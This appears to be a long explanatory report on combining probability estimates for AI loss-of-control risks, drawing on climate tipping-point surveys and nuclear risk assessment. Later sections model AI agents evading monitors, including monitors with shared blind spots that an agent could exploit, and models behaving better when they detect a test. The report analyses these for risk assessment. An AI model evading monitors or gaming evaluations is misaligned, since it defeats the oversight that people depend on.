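Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about words. They asked some students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The estimates for "-ing" words were about three times as high, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Correcting the ratio between the estimates by a factor of three would remove the contradiction, but it would also imply that every seven-letter word with "n" in sixth place ends in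 "-ing", and "present" and "content" do not. If only half of these words end in "-ing", the ratio has to be corrected by a factor of six.

Asking the AI expert one more question can change the result just as much. Suppose the expert says that one in ten futures with active evasion would lead to takeover. The nearest consistent answers are then about 0.5% for takeover and 4.5% for evasion, so the figure for takeover is about a tenth of what it was. Assessors can't tell from this method which of the original answers was mistaken, or whether any was, since the expert may have had in mind a stricter kind of evasion that some takeovers would not involve. They would do better to show the expert the contradiction and ask what to change.

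How far to trust automatic repair of inconsistent probabilities depends on why people give them. Tversky and Kahneman quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". If so, small corrections could recover what the person really believes. Tversky and Kahneman doubted it, and wrote in 1983 that nobody had a satisfactory way to reconcile inconsistent probabilities.

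Consistent answers can still be wrong. A computer could choose 16 random numbers, one for each combination of the four notions, and scale them to add up to 100%. The results would satisfy every rule of probability but contain no information about AI.

### Averaging experts who mean different things

Averaging helps only if the experts are answering the same question. Suppose ten experts all think there is a 95% chance that some AI agent will evade a monitor for at least an hour during 2030, and a 10% chance that one will do so for at least a month. They are asked only for the probability of "active evasion". Five think of the first event and answer 95%, while the other five think of the second and answer 10%. The average is 52.5%, which doesn't match their estimate for either event. The experts seem to disagree about the risk, but they have only interpreted the term differently.

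Experts can also seem to agree when they don't. If one gives 30% to evasion lasting an hour and another gives 30% to evasion lasting a month, the second is much more worried.

When experts define events differently, averaging their joint probabilities can suggest a link that none of them believes in. Suppose half the experts set a low threshold for what counts as over-reliance and oversight erosion, and give each a probability of 80%. The other half set a high threshold and give each 10%. All of them think the two events are independent, so the first group puts the chance of both at 64% and the second at 1%. The averages are 45% for each event and 32.5% for both, but two independent events with a 45% chance each would both happen only about 20% of the time. Readers would conclude that the two events are closely linked, when the difference arises because the experts who set a low threshold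 for one also did so for the other.

If the two groups instead used the same definitions but disagreed about the future, that link would be informative. Widespread over-reliance would then suggest that the pessimists were right, and so that oversight erosion was more likely too. The averages are identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which kind of disagreement the experts had.

Averaging experts' conditional probabilities can mislead even when everyone uses the same definitions. Suppose one expert gives over-reliance a 10% chance and, if it happens, gives oversight a 90% chance of eroding too. Another expert gives 50% and 10%. Their conditional probabilities average 50%. But their joint probabilities are 9% and 5%, which average 7%, and their probabilities for over-reliance average 30%. Dividing 7% by 30% gives a conditional probability of about 23%. It is safer to average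 the joint and marginal probabilities first and then calculate the conditional ones.

Assessors could have experts classify sample cases before giving probabilities, to separate disagreements about words from disagreements about facts. One case might be an agent that switches off its monitor because it has misread an instruction, and another might be a hospital whose doctors can still work without AI but only half as fast. If the experts classify these differently, the assessors can tighten the definition or ask everyone for a probability under each reading.

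## How has climate science reported separate hazards that affect one another?

Climate scientists have asked experts how one hazard would change the chance of another. Warming could trigger several large changes that affect one another. If the Greenland ice sheet melted, for example, the fresh water could weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, and weaker currents would cool Greenland. Researchers call the threshold for such a change a *tipping point*, because a little extra warming beyond it pushes part of the climate into a different state.

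### Five tipping events

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) is the study that most resembles what separate likelihoods for AI would require. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 climate scientists filled in its computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The table gives the study's definitions of the five main events.

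| Event | What counts as the event | Experts who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation reorganises | Deep mixing in the Labrador Sea stops permanently, and the flow of deep water between Greenland and Scotland falls by at least 80% | 16 |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | Greenland becomes largely ice-free | 13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | West Antarctica becomes a group of islands | 14 |
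| Amazon rainforest dies back | At least half of its area becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | Average conditions in the tropical Pacific become more like those of an El Niño year | 10 |

An ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, so the researchers asked about *triggering* each event, meaning either starting it or making it inevitable. The experts gave separate answers for warming of below 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C between 2000 and 2200, so they didn't have to predict how much the world would warm. For the Amazon, they also had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest, which kept logging and farming out of the estimate.

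Experts gave probability ranges instead of single figures. They first judged whether triggering the event was more likely than not, then ruled out verbal labels (such as "unlikely") that clearly didn't fit, and finally gave a lowest and highest probability. A third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. Experts could also decline to give a probability, and did so in 21% of responses, sometimes because they thought the models were inconclusive.

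Despite this uncertainty, most of the experts on Greenland and the Amazon put even the bottom of their range at 50% or more if warming exceeded 4 °C.

### How one event changes the chance of another

Five events make 20 ordered pairs, because Greenland affecting the Atlantic counts separately from the Atlantic affecting Greenland. For each pair, the researchers asked experts whether learning that the first event had been triggered would raise or lower their probability for the second. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 of the 20 pairs, and in seven of those the majority expected an increase.

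The experts then gave a range for the factor by which the effect would multiply the original probability. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026) cites some of these factors. Melting in Greenland could make a collapse of the Atlantic circulation up to ten times as likely, while a collapse could reduce the probability of melting in Greenland to as little as a tenth of its original value. A single joint probability for the two events would have hidden this difference, because it doesn't show which event came first.

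Kriegler and colleagues asked for only one range of factors per pair, whatever the level of warming. This kept the questionnaire manageable, but a factor that makes sense for an unlikely event can be impossible for a likelier one. For example, an event with a 5% chance can become ten times as likely, but the same increase would push a 30% chance above 100%. The researchers tested how much this shortcut affected their results.

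### How they reached 16% and 56%

The main results put the chance of triggering at least one of the five events at 16% or more for warming of 2 to 4 °C, and at 56% or more for warming above 4 °C.

To calculate these figures, the researchers first combined the experts' ranges for each event, mainly using experts who considered that event their strongest subject. They had no good evidence about whose judgement was best, so they let each expert's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share and chose the weights that gave the lowest result. In effect, this averages the lower half of the experts' minimum probabilities.

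They then used the factors to limit how far the events could overlap. The chance that at least one event happens can be as low as the chance of the most likely one, but only if the others never happen without it. The factors can rule that out. Suppose two events each have a 20% chance, and learning that one had happened would at most double the chance of the other, to 40%. Both would happen in at most 8% of futures (40% of 20%), so at least one would happen in at least 32%. Without the limit on overlap, the minimum would be 20%. The real calculation was more complicated because it involved five events and the factors depended on which came first.

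The researchers therefore didn't need to assume that the events were independent. As in the earlier worked example, more overlap lowers the chance of at least one event but raises the chance of several at once. The paper gives no headline figure for the chance of several at once.

The cautious weighting made a large difference, as the table shows.

| Warming since 2000 | Minimum chance of at least one event, equal weights | Minimum chance, cautious weights |
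|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper limit was close to 100% in every case except one, where it was 86%. For warming of 2 to 4 °C, the full range was therefore 16% to about 100%. But the press office of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where Kriegler worked, announced that scientists estimated a one in six chance that at least one event would be triggered. This presented the 16% minimum as a best estimate.

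Like the AI survey by Saeri and colleagues, the study also had to combine answers from different specialists. To check the result, the researchers repeated the calculation many times, each time using one specialist's figures for each event. At least 96% of the results fell within the cautious range.

The volunteers may have been unusually worried about tipping points, and being asked about an event may have led some to give it a chance above zero. Kriegler and colleagues argue that ranges reduce the second problem because a doubtful expert could set the bottom of the range at zero. Experts used this option in 71% of cases for low warming but only 10% for high warming.

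### When several ice sheets melt faster than expected

Ten years later, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) studied how dependence affects the size of a disaster. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, they asked 22 specialists how much Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each add to sea level. The three contributions can be added together because no water is counted twice, but adding their extremes is difficult.

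For example, the experts' combined estimates for 2300 with 5 °C of warming gave East Antarctica a 5% chance of adding more than 498 cm to sea level. The equivalent levels were 332 cm for Greenland and 378 cm for West Antarctica. These add up to 1,208 cm, but the total would have a 5% chance of exceeding that only if all three ice sheets always reached their extremes together. If the ice sheets were independent, the level would be 823 cm. Bamber and colleagues calculated 966 cm using the experts' views about dependence. Adding the three extremes would therefore have overstated the level by a quarter, and assuming independence would have understated it by about 15%.

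To measure dependence, the researchers asked experts two questions about pairs of processes, such as meltwater running off Greenland and ice sliding into the sea there. The first was how likely one process was to exceed the expert's middle estimate for it if the other exceeded its own. The second was how likely one was to exceed the level that the expert gave it only a 5% chance of exceeding, if the other did the same. For independent processes, the answers would be 50% and 5%.

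The second question matters because processes that are weakly linked in ordinary conditions can be strongly linked in extreme ones. A common statistical model can't capture this because it treats the most extreme outcomes as almost independent, however strong the ordinary link is. In a briefing for the experts, Bamber and colleagues gave an example with ten linked quantities. Ignoring the links would make a total with a true chance of one in a thousand appear less likely than one in 700 billion.

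There were 36 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about those they considered most important, including three links between ice sheets. Experts could answer in words if they preferred. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) explains how these words were converted into numbers. For instance, "positive" meant 70% for the first question and 50% for the second.

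In their reanalysis of the estimates for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, accounting for dependence raised the chance that the ice sheets would add more than two metres to sea level from 1% to 4.8%. The average contribution stayed at about 59 cm and the middle estimate fell slightly, from 48 to 44 cm, so a report that gave only averages would have missed almost the whole effect.

These results depend on fewer experts than the 22 who took part. The researchers excluded two for misunderstanding definitions or baseline figures. The other 20 answered 16 test questions about ice for which the answers were known, and only the eight whose probabilities were accurate enough counted towards the main results. Two of those eight had more than half the weight, and one of the two expected almost twice as much sea-level rise from the ice sheets as the other. The experts also judged dependence only for 2100 with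 5 °C of warming, so the figures for 2300 rely on the assumption that the same links would hold two centuries later.

Some answers were also hard to reconcile. One expert described two processes in Greenland as unrelated in ordinary conditions but strongly linked in extreme ones, and linked each of them strongly to a third process. The researchers couldn't find a model that matched all these answers.

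### What the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, publishes many separate findings rather than combining all the dangers of climate change into one probability. It describes the uncertainty of these findings using two scales.

Its *likelihood* scale gives words fixed numerical meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. The *confidence* scale has no percentages and runs from very low to very high, depending on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

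*Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (Lam and Majszak, 2022) quotes a finding from the IPCC's 2021 report that gives both a likelihood and a confidence level: average rainfall over land has *likely* increased since 1950, with *medium confidence*. In the same report, the IPCC states with high confidence that tipping points such as forest dieback "cannot be ruled out", which is different from saying that dieback is likely. When an assessment of AI reports that some experts find loss of control "implausible", readers can't tell whether those experts have strong evidence against it or see little evidence for it.

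The IPCC also separates different degrees of change in the same system. In 2021 it judged that the Atlantic circulation was very likely to weaken this century, but it had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse completely before 2100. It had previously called a collapse "very unlikely", but newer research suggested that fast warming could cause one even before the climate reached the usual threshold. None of the latest generation of climate models showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC had become less sure that the models were right, so it replaced the probability with a weaker statement. An assessment of AI could likewise give separate findings for mild and severe oversight erosion.

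The IPCC makes a similar adjustment for temperature forecasts. It calls the range that contains 90% of model results only "likely", partly because experts doubt that the models cover all the uncertainty.

Many climate findings apply to a single hazard in a single region. The 2021 report assessed changes in extreme heat, heavy rain and drought separately for each part of the world, and marked regions where data were limited or studies disagreed. An assessment of AI could do the same for over-reliance in medicine, tax collection and banking, where the evidence is uneven.

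The IPCC groups climate risks into five overlapping *Reasons for Concern*: threats to unique ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large-scale abrupt changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. For example, a drought that ruined poor farmers would be extreme weather, add to the damage worldwide, and affect how unevenly harm is distributed. The IPCC rates the risk for each reason from undetectable to very high at different levels of warming, and doesn't add the ratings up. This avoids double counting, but it doesn't show how likely it is that at least one serious harm will occur. Readers also can't convert a rating into a probability, because it partly reflects how severe the harm would be.

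The IPCC gives *compound events* their own findings. These are combinations of hazards, or of the conditions behind them, that create a greater danger together, such as a river flooding just as a storm pushes the sea inland. The 2021 report found that human influence had likely increased the chance of compound extreme events since the 1950s. The panel had high confidence that heatwaves and droughts were happening together more often worldwide, and medium confidence that compound flooding had increased in some places. Assessing a combination directly can be more useful than inferring it from separate findings. The parts don't have to be extreme. A fairly high river and a fairly high sea can together flood a town whose defences would have held back either one.

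### How far to trust the experts

Lam and Majszak point out that research on how tipping points interact relies heavily on a few expert surveys, especially the one by Kriegler and colleagues. Other researchers have used the experts' answers from that survey in simulations of tipping cascades and in an economic model of climate policy. Several papers may therefore appear to support one another when they partly rely on the same answers from 2005 and 2006. By 2022, nobody had repeated the survey, although much new evidence had appeared.

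The experts' judgements aren't independent of climate models either. Scientists use judgement to build and adjust models, and then learn from the results. Modellers have tended to discard simulations with abrupt changes, so experts who rely on the remaining ones may underestimate tipping points.

Values can affect the answers too. The participants worked in nine countries, all in the global North. To discourage overconfidence, the survey asked them to imagine a colleague judging their work 20 years later. This request encouraged wider ranges, but Lam and Majszak suggest it could also make experts more likely to underestimate a real danger.

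Lam and Majszak don't conclude that scientists should stop asking experts. Models may leave out important processes, and complex ones take too much computing time to run often enough to study rare events. Experts can combine model results with theory and with evidence of abrupt changes in the distant past. They also cite a 2021 review by Wunderling and colleagues, which found that later research generally supported and refined the survey's results.

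*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises a more fundamental objection. Expert probabilities are most useful when researchers can test them against known data, which is difficult for events nobody has observed and poorly understood processes. The paper cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what experts know about future sea-level rise fits too many sets of probabilities to justify choosing one.

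Kurowicka and colleagues reply that calling uncertainty "deep" doesn't remove the need for judgement. They fear people would go back to informal discussions in which nobody tests the experts or records their reasoning. Cooke developed the weighting method used in the ice-sheet study, so he has an interest in defending it, but governments do have to decide how high to build sea walls. The method's main weakness is that a glaciologist who does well on 16 questions about measured ice may still be wrong about a collapse that nobody has seen.

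### What newer assessments have changed

Researchers now know more about individual tipping points. Bara and colleagues draw on a 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, which estimated how much warming might trigger each one and how long the resulting change would take. The review put the threshold at about 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and about 4 °C for the Atlantic circulation. Scientists now dispute whether El Niño has a tipping point.

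The links between tipping points are still much less certain. A 2024 review by Wunderling and colleagues covered 19 of these links and described their strength in words such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong". Researchers don't agree on the direction of some links. Melting in West Antarctica, for instance, might strengthen the Atlantic circulation or weaken it. The *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2025 covers more links but doesn't mention their strength.

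Bara and colleagues needed numbers for their model, so they converted the words back into factors by comparing them with the answers Kriegler and colleagues had collected. A strong link, for example, became a factor of up to ten. Their 2026 model therefore depends partly on judgements experts made 20 years earlier.

They ran the model with 500 different sets of possible link strengths. The links increased the overall risk, but their effect on the expected number of tipped systems was fairly small because some links are protective. The effects on individual systems were larger, and a single total would have hidden much of this. With warming held at around 3 °C for thousands of years, the links raised the risk of an Atlantic collapse by about 30%, and a collapse would help to protect Greenland.

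Some researchers are trying to avoid asking experts. *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (2025) uses an algorithm that steers simulations towards rare events in a controlled way, then calculates how likely those events would be without the steering. This lets researchers study a chain of events that ordinary simulations would rarely produce, but the result can only be as accurate as the simulated climate.

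### What could work for AI

Assessors could ask AI experts for factors too. In the earlier example, over-reliance has a 40% chance and oversight erosion a 25% chance, which rises to 50% if there is over-reliance. An expert would only have to say that over-reliance doubles the chance of oversight erosion. A computer could immediately check that the factor is possible, which here means at most 2.5.

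For AI takeover, it would make sense to ask experts about the probability of triggering as well as the probability of the final outcome. People might lose the ability to prevent a takeover years before AI systems had decisive power, just as an ice sheet can be certain to melt long before it is gone. Experts might give very different probabilities for triggering and for the final outcome.

Problems with AI systems could also combine, as hazards do in compound events. Suppose reviewers check only half of an AI system's work, and the system occasionally hides its mistakes. Neither problem might be serious enough to count as oversight erosion or active evasion, but together they could let a dangerous fault through. A survey that asked only whether each kind of loss of control would cross its own threshold would miss this case, so assessors would need to describe such combinations and ask about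 them directly.

The way climate surveys fix the level of warming would be harder to copy for AI, because AI progress has no agreed measure equivalent to degrees Celsius. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is one candidate, but it is a poor guide to how well they can deceive people or how much power people give them. Climate researchers also have estimates of the warming that would trigger each event, while AI experts don't agree on which combination of abilities would make a takeover possible.

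Climate models are imperfect, but they rest on physics that won't change by 2100, and scientists can test them against the past. Nobody can simulate a society with far more advanced AI in the same way, and there has never been an AI takeover to study. Evidence about over-reliance and oversight erosion is easier to collect, because researchers can already measure what doctors and programmers do.

Shared definitions depend partly on effort. Kriegler and colleagues had to change their definition of the El Niño event while experts were revising their answers, and Bamber and colleagues had to exclude people who had misunderstood their definitions. AI researchers could do similar work, though they would start with more disagreement about what the terms mean.

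Unlike ice sheets, people and AI systems can respond to research, and this is the most difficult difference to handle. An AI model that detects a test may behave better until the test is over, and companies might add safeguards once they notice a problem. A survey would therefore have to tell experts what response to assume. Otherwise, two experts could give different factors only because they expected different responses.

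## How does nuclear safety add accident risks without counting any twice?

The climate researchers had to ask experts how far separate hazards overlap. Within a single reactor, nuclear engineers avoid most of this problem by defining accidents so that they can't overlap. Using a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*, they describe each possible accident as one complete chain of events and count each chain once. Accidents can still overlap when a site has several reactors, because one earthquake can damage them all.

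### From a power cut to a release

An assessment starts by listing *initiating events*, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, that disturb a reactor and force its safety systems to respond. For each event, engineers draw an *event tree*, which branches at each yes-or-no question about what happens next. A complete path through the tree is an *accident sequence*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses grid power once every 20 years on average, or 50,000 times in a million years of operation. Its backup generators fail in 1% of these cases. In 10% of those failures, the crew is too slow to restore power and the nuclear fuel overheats, which engineers call *core damage*. In 10% of core damage cases, a large amount of radioactive material escapes from the containment building.

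| Accident sequence | Times in a million years | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 49,500 | No core damage |
| Generators fail, crew restores power in time | 450 | No core damage |
| Generators fail, power stays off, containment holds | 45 | Core damage, small release |
| Generators fail, power stays off, containment fails | 5 | Core damage, large release |

Each loss of power follows exactly one of these paths, because the generators can't both work and fail. Engineers can therefore add the paths that lead to core damage, which happens 45 + 5 = 50 times in a million years. As a check, all four rows add up to the 50,000 power cuts at the start of the tree.

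Each percentage is conditional on the steps before it. If the storms that disable generators also block roads, engineers can raise the 10% estimate for restoring power too late without changing the percentages for the other steps.

The 1% for the generators comes from a *fault tree*, which traces a failure back to its causes. A flat battery or an engine fault could stop a generator, and the reactor loses backup power only if both generators stop. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time.

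A real assessment has too many sequences to report one by one, so engineers group them by the state of the plant, and then into *release categories* by what escapes and when. They word the definitions so that the groups don't overlap. For the Surry plant in Virginia, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used five groups for accidents that begin with equipment faults or operator errors. One was for total loss of power, another for failure to shut the reactor down, and a third for all disturbances except those two. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, which compares the results for Surry and four other plants, explains that the choice of groups is a matter of convenience. Engineers could draw the boundaries elsewhere without changing the total, as long as each sequence still belonged to exactly one group.

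### Separate results for one plant

The Surry figures come from *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. The NRC studied five American plants and also covered fires and earthquakes for two of them. The table shows how often the NRC expected core damage at one Surry reactor. "Internal events" are mainly equipment faults and operator errors, and fires have their own row.

| What starts the accident | Median, per 100,000 years | Mean, per 100,000 years | 90% range |
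|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 to 13 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore forecast | 1.5 | 12 | 0.04 to 44 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI forecast | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.03 to 10 |
| Fires | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.05 to 3.8 |

Earthquakes have two rows because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced different forecasts of how often strong shaking would hit the site. Livermore allowed for much more uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, while EPRI mapped the region's earthquake zones in finer detail. The NRC considered both methods sound and reported both results. It used the same plant model for both, so the difference between 12 and 2.5 comes entirely from the forecasts.

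The means add up to 17.1 cases of core damage per 100,000 years with Livermore's forecast and 7.6 with EPRI's. A reader who saw only one total would not know that the choice of forecast can more than double the estimated risk.

As in the earlier example with three experts, means can be added but medians can't. The NRC also divided internal events into seven smaller groups. The groups' means add up to 4.0, the same as the overall mean, but their medians add up to only 1.6, compared with an overall median of 2.3. The choice between means and medians also affects which danger looks worst. Internal events have the highest median, but earthquakes have the highest mean on Livermore's forecast, because a small chance of very frequent damage raises the mean a great deal.

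### Why a correct total can still mislead

Engineers can add risks from different hazards only if no accident appears under two of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) describes several ways double counting can happen. For example, the model for internal events often includes power cuts caused by bad weather, so a separate model of storms may count the same power cuts again.

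Analysts can avoid double counting by dividing initiating events into groups that don't overlap before adding their risks. For high wind and extreme rain, one model would cover wind without rain, another rain without wind, and a third both together. Analysts would still have to estimate how often wind and rain coincide.

The outcomes also have to be comparable. Engineers often define core damage by the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, with 1,200 °C as a common limit. For used fuel in a storage pool, they may instead count any accident that leaves the fuel uncovered by water. The IAEA warns that adding the frequencies of these two kinds of accident may mean little, and that it makes more sense to combine the resulting radioactive releases or their effects on health. AI takeover and over-reliance on AI differ far more than these two kinds of fuel damage, so combining their risks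 would require a common measure of harm.

Even when no accident is counted twice, a total can combine careful estimates with crude ones. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (published by the NRC as NUREG-1855), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) say that adding the results for different hazards is mathematically correct, but warn that some models are much more pessimistic than others. For example, to avoid tracing every cable in the plant, analysts studying a fire may assume that some backup systems won't work, which makes fires look more dangerous than they are.

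Suppose engineers use a detailed model to estimate that internal events would damage the core 2 times per 100,000 years, and a rough model to estimate that fires would do so 8 times. Fires seem to cause 80% of the risk, so the owner spends the safety budget on them. But if tracing the cables would have lowered the fire estimate to 1, internal events were the larger danger. A pessimistic estimate is usually safe when engineers look at one hazard, but in a comparison it makes every other hazard look less important.

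The IAEA describes a related problem in new reactor designs, where earthquakes can be so much more likely and more uncertain than other causes of accidents that they account for almost all of the total risk. Halving the risk from floods would then barely change the total, even if doing so were cheap and worthwhile.

Drouin and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers the result for each hazard *as well as* the total, so that they can see where the pessimistic assumptions are. An AI assessment would have more reason to do this, because the evidence behind its estimates would be even more uneven.

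### Two reactors on one site

Engineers traditionally assessed each reactor separately, even at sites with several. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) says the disaster showed the need to study accidents that involve more than one reactor.

Suppose two identical reactors each suffer core damage 10 times in a million years on average, and two of those 10 accidents damage both reactors. The site then averages 18 accidents in a million years: eight that damage only the first reactor, eight that damage only the second, and two that damage both. Adding 10 and 10 gives 20 because it counts the two shared accidents twice.

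This is the inclusion-exclusion rule again, and the number of outcomes grows as quickly as it did for the four notions. In the IAEA's example, two reactors and a fuel pool have seven possible combinations of damage. With *n* sources there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and the IAEA expects that analysts of large sites will often settle for rough upper limits.

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report estimates for an American site with two nearly identical reactors. They put core damage at 12.5 cases per 100,000 years for each reactor, including 1.3 in which both are damaged. Adding the two reactors' frequencies gives 25, but this counts the cases of damage to both twice. Subtracting 1.3 gives 23.7 for damage to at least one reactor, so the sum of 25 is only 5 or 6% too high.

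Assuming the reactors were independent would cause a far bigger error. Both would suffer core damage in the same year about once in 64 million years, while Cooper and Kuritzky's figure is about once in 77,000 years, more than 800 times as often. When events are rare, their overlap barely affects the chance that at least one happens, but it can greatly change the chance that they happen together. In the earlier AI example, the overlap affected both chances because over-reliance and oversight erosion were common.

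The overlap also depends on what starts the accident. When the site loses grid power, about 5% or less of the core damage at one reactor coincides with damage at the other, compared with 100% in the strongest earthquakes. Earthquakes cause just over half of the double accidents, and loss of the water supply that cools essential equipment causes another quarter. A single average for how closely two reactors are linked would hide these differences. Similarly, an average for the link between over-reliance and oversight erosion might combine a strong link in some industries with almost none in others.

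Links between reactors can also protect them. At Surry, pipes between the two units let each use the other's water and pumping capacity. The NRC estimated that such connections cut core damage from internal events by about two-thirds.

### When one cause disables several safeguards

A *common-cause failure* happens when a single cause disables several parts meant to back one another up. One technician might set every water-level sensor wrongly, or a batch of valves might share a manufacturing fault. A fault tree that treats the parts as independent will then make the system look much safer than it is.

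Fires can be even worse, because they can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to stop it. A fire in one room at Surry could cut off cooling to the reactor's pump seals, making them leak, and also disable the system that should replace the lost water. The NRC found that core damage could follow without any other equipment failing, although operators might prevent it by using water from the other reactor.

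Cooper and Kuritzky use a simple model of common causes, based on a *coupling factor* between 0 and 1. Suppose a grid failure affects both reactors, and the first suffers core damage. The probability that the second does too is

*c* + *p* − *c* × *p*,

where *c* is the coupling factor, or the chance that the same cause damages the second reactor, and *p* is the chance that it suffers damage for reasons of its own. Subtracting *c* × *p* removes the overlap, as before.

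This could explain the two shared accidents in the invented example. Suppose the grid fails once in 100 years and each reactor then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, so each reactor has an accident once in 100,000 years. With a coupling factor of 0.2, the second reactor is damaged in about 20% of the first one's accidents (0.2 + 0.001 − 0.0002). That gives about two double accidents in a million years. With a coupling factor of 0, there would be one in 100 million years.

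The result depends almost entirely on the coupling factor, which engineers often can't measure because common-cause failures are too rare to provide much data, especially for large groups of parts. Cooper and Kuritzky therefore use 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1 for certain very large groups, values they describe as deliberately pessimistic.

The same model could apply to AI monitoring. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of an agent's attempts to evade control. If the monitors fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both. If they are built on the same AI model and share some blind spots, with a coupling factor of 0.2, then 10% × (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02) = 2.8% get past both, nearly three times as many. The company could estimate the factor by planting test cases and counting how often both monitors miss the same ones, although an agent looking for shared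 blind spots would probably find more than random tests would.

### The argument over the first study

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC completed in 1975, was the first assessment of this kind. It found that serious accidents were more likely than experts had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant. It concluded that the overall risk was quite low compared with other natural and man-made dangers.

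In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but it did not reject the method. According to the NRC, the review and the policy guidance that followed in January 1979 made its staff much more cautious about using such assessments.

Two months after that guidance, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Both major investigations recommended that the NRC make more use of probabilistic assessment alongside its traditional methods. The agency spent the next decade improving its data and its models of human error and common-cause failure.

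One stated aim of NUREG-1150 was to answer criticism of the 1975 study by quantifying the uncertainty. Panels of outside and government experts supplied probability distributions for important quantities that nobody could measure well. The NRC's first draft, in 1987, still drew about 800 pages of comments, and the criticism led the agency to rewrite it and have a new committee review it for a year. One set of reviewers considered the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed that nobody should use the draft's results any longer.

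At Surry, the old study had estimated 4.6 cases of core damage from internal events per 100,000 years, which is within the new 90% range of 0.7 to 13. This agreement was partly luck, because two large changes had roughly cancelled out. Engineers had discovered that pump seals could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold, but the new connections between the reactors had made leaks easier to deal with.

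The 1975 study also used simplified methods for fires and earthquakes, and mostly concluded that they added little. In the later Surry figures, fires and earthquakes account for nearly half of the mean total with EPRI's earthquake forecast and more than three quarters with Livermore's. A wider range around the original estimate for internal events would not have corrected this, because the missing risk came from events that the engineers had not studied closely.

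For this reason, the NRC advises caution with any estimate below one in 100,000 years. At that level, the accidents that analysts left out may matter more than those they counted. A very low estimate for AI takeover would deserve the same caution, because it might mean only that the assessors had thought of few ways it could happen.

### Which kinds of AI loss of control fit

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a version of the method for AI systems. Assessors first look for hazards by sampling from the many ways a system might cause harm. They then trace chains of cause and effect forwards from a hazard and backwards from a harm, much as event trees and fault trees do. Finally, they record how uncertain they are and why. A workbook guides them through these steps.

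This could make an assessor's reasoning much easier to check, but sampling hazards does not produce mutually exclusive sequences. One assessor might list "the model deceives its overseers" and another "the model copies itself to an outside server". A single incident could involve both, so adding their probabilities would count that incident twice. A sample can also miss hazards, as the mechanics' fault trees did.

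Active evasion fits best of the four notions. The initiating event could be an agent running into a restriction that blocks its task. Suppose this happens 10,000 times a year at one company, and the agent tries to get round the restriction in 1% of cases. Suppose also that monitoring stops 90% of these attempts in time, and staff later contain 90% of the rest.

| Sequence | Times a year |
|---|---|
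| Agent respects the restriction | 9,900 |
| Agent tries to get round it, monitoring stops it | 90 |
| Monitoring misses it, staff contain it later | 9 |
| Monitoring misses it, staff fail to contain it | 1 |

The company could estimate the 1% from its records, but its estimate would be too low if agents sometimes evaded control without anyone noticing. Engineers rarely have this problem with core damage, which is hard to miss. The last row is even harder to estimate because it depends on events that may never have happened.

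Oversight erosion fits less well as a separate accident because it mostly changes the probabilities in other trees. If monitoring stopped only 60% of attempts, 40 would get past it each year instead of 10, and staff would fail to contain four instead of one. An estimate for evasion therefore already assumes some level of oversight, so adding a separate figure for the harm from weak oversight could count the three extra failures twice.

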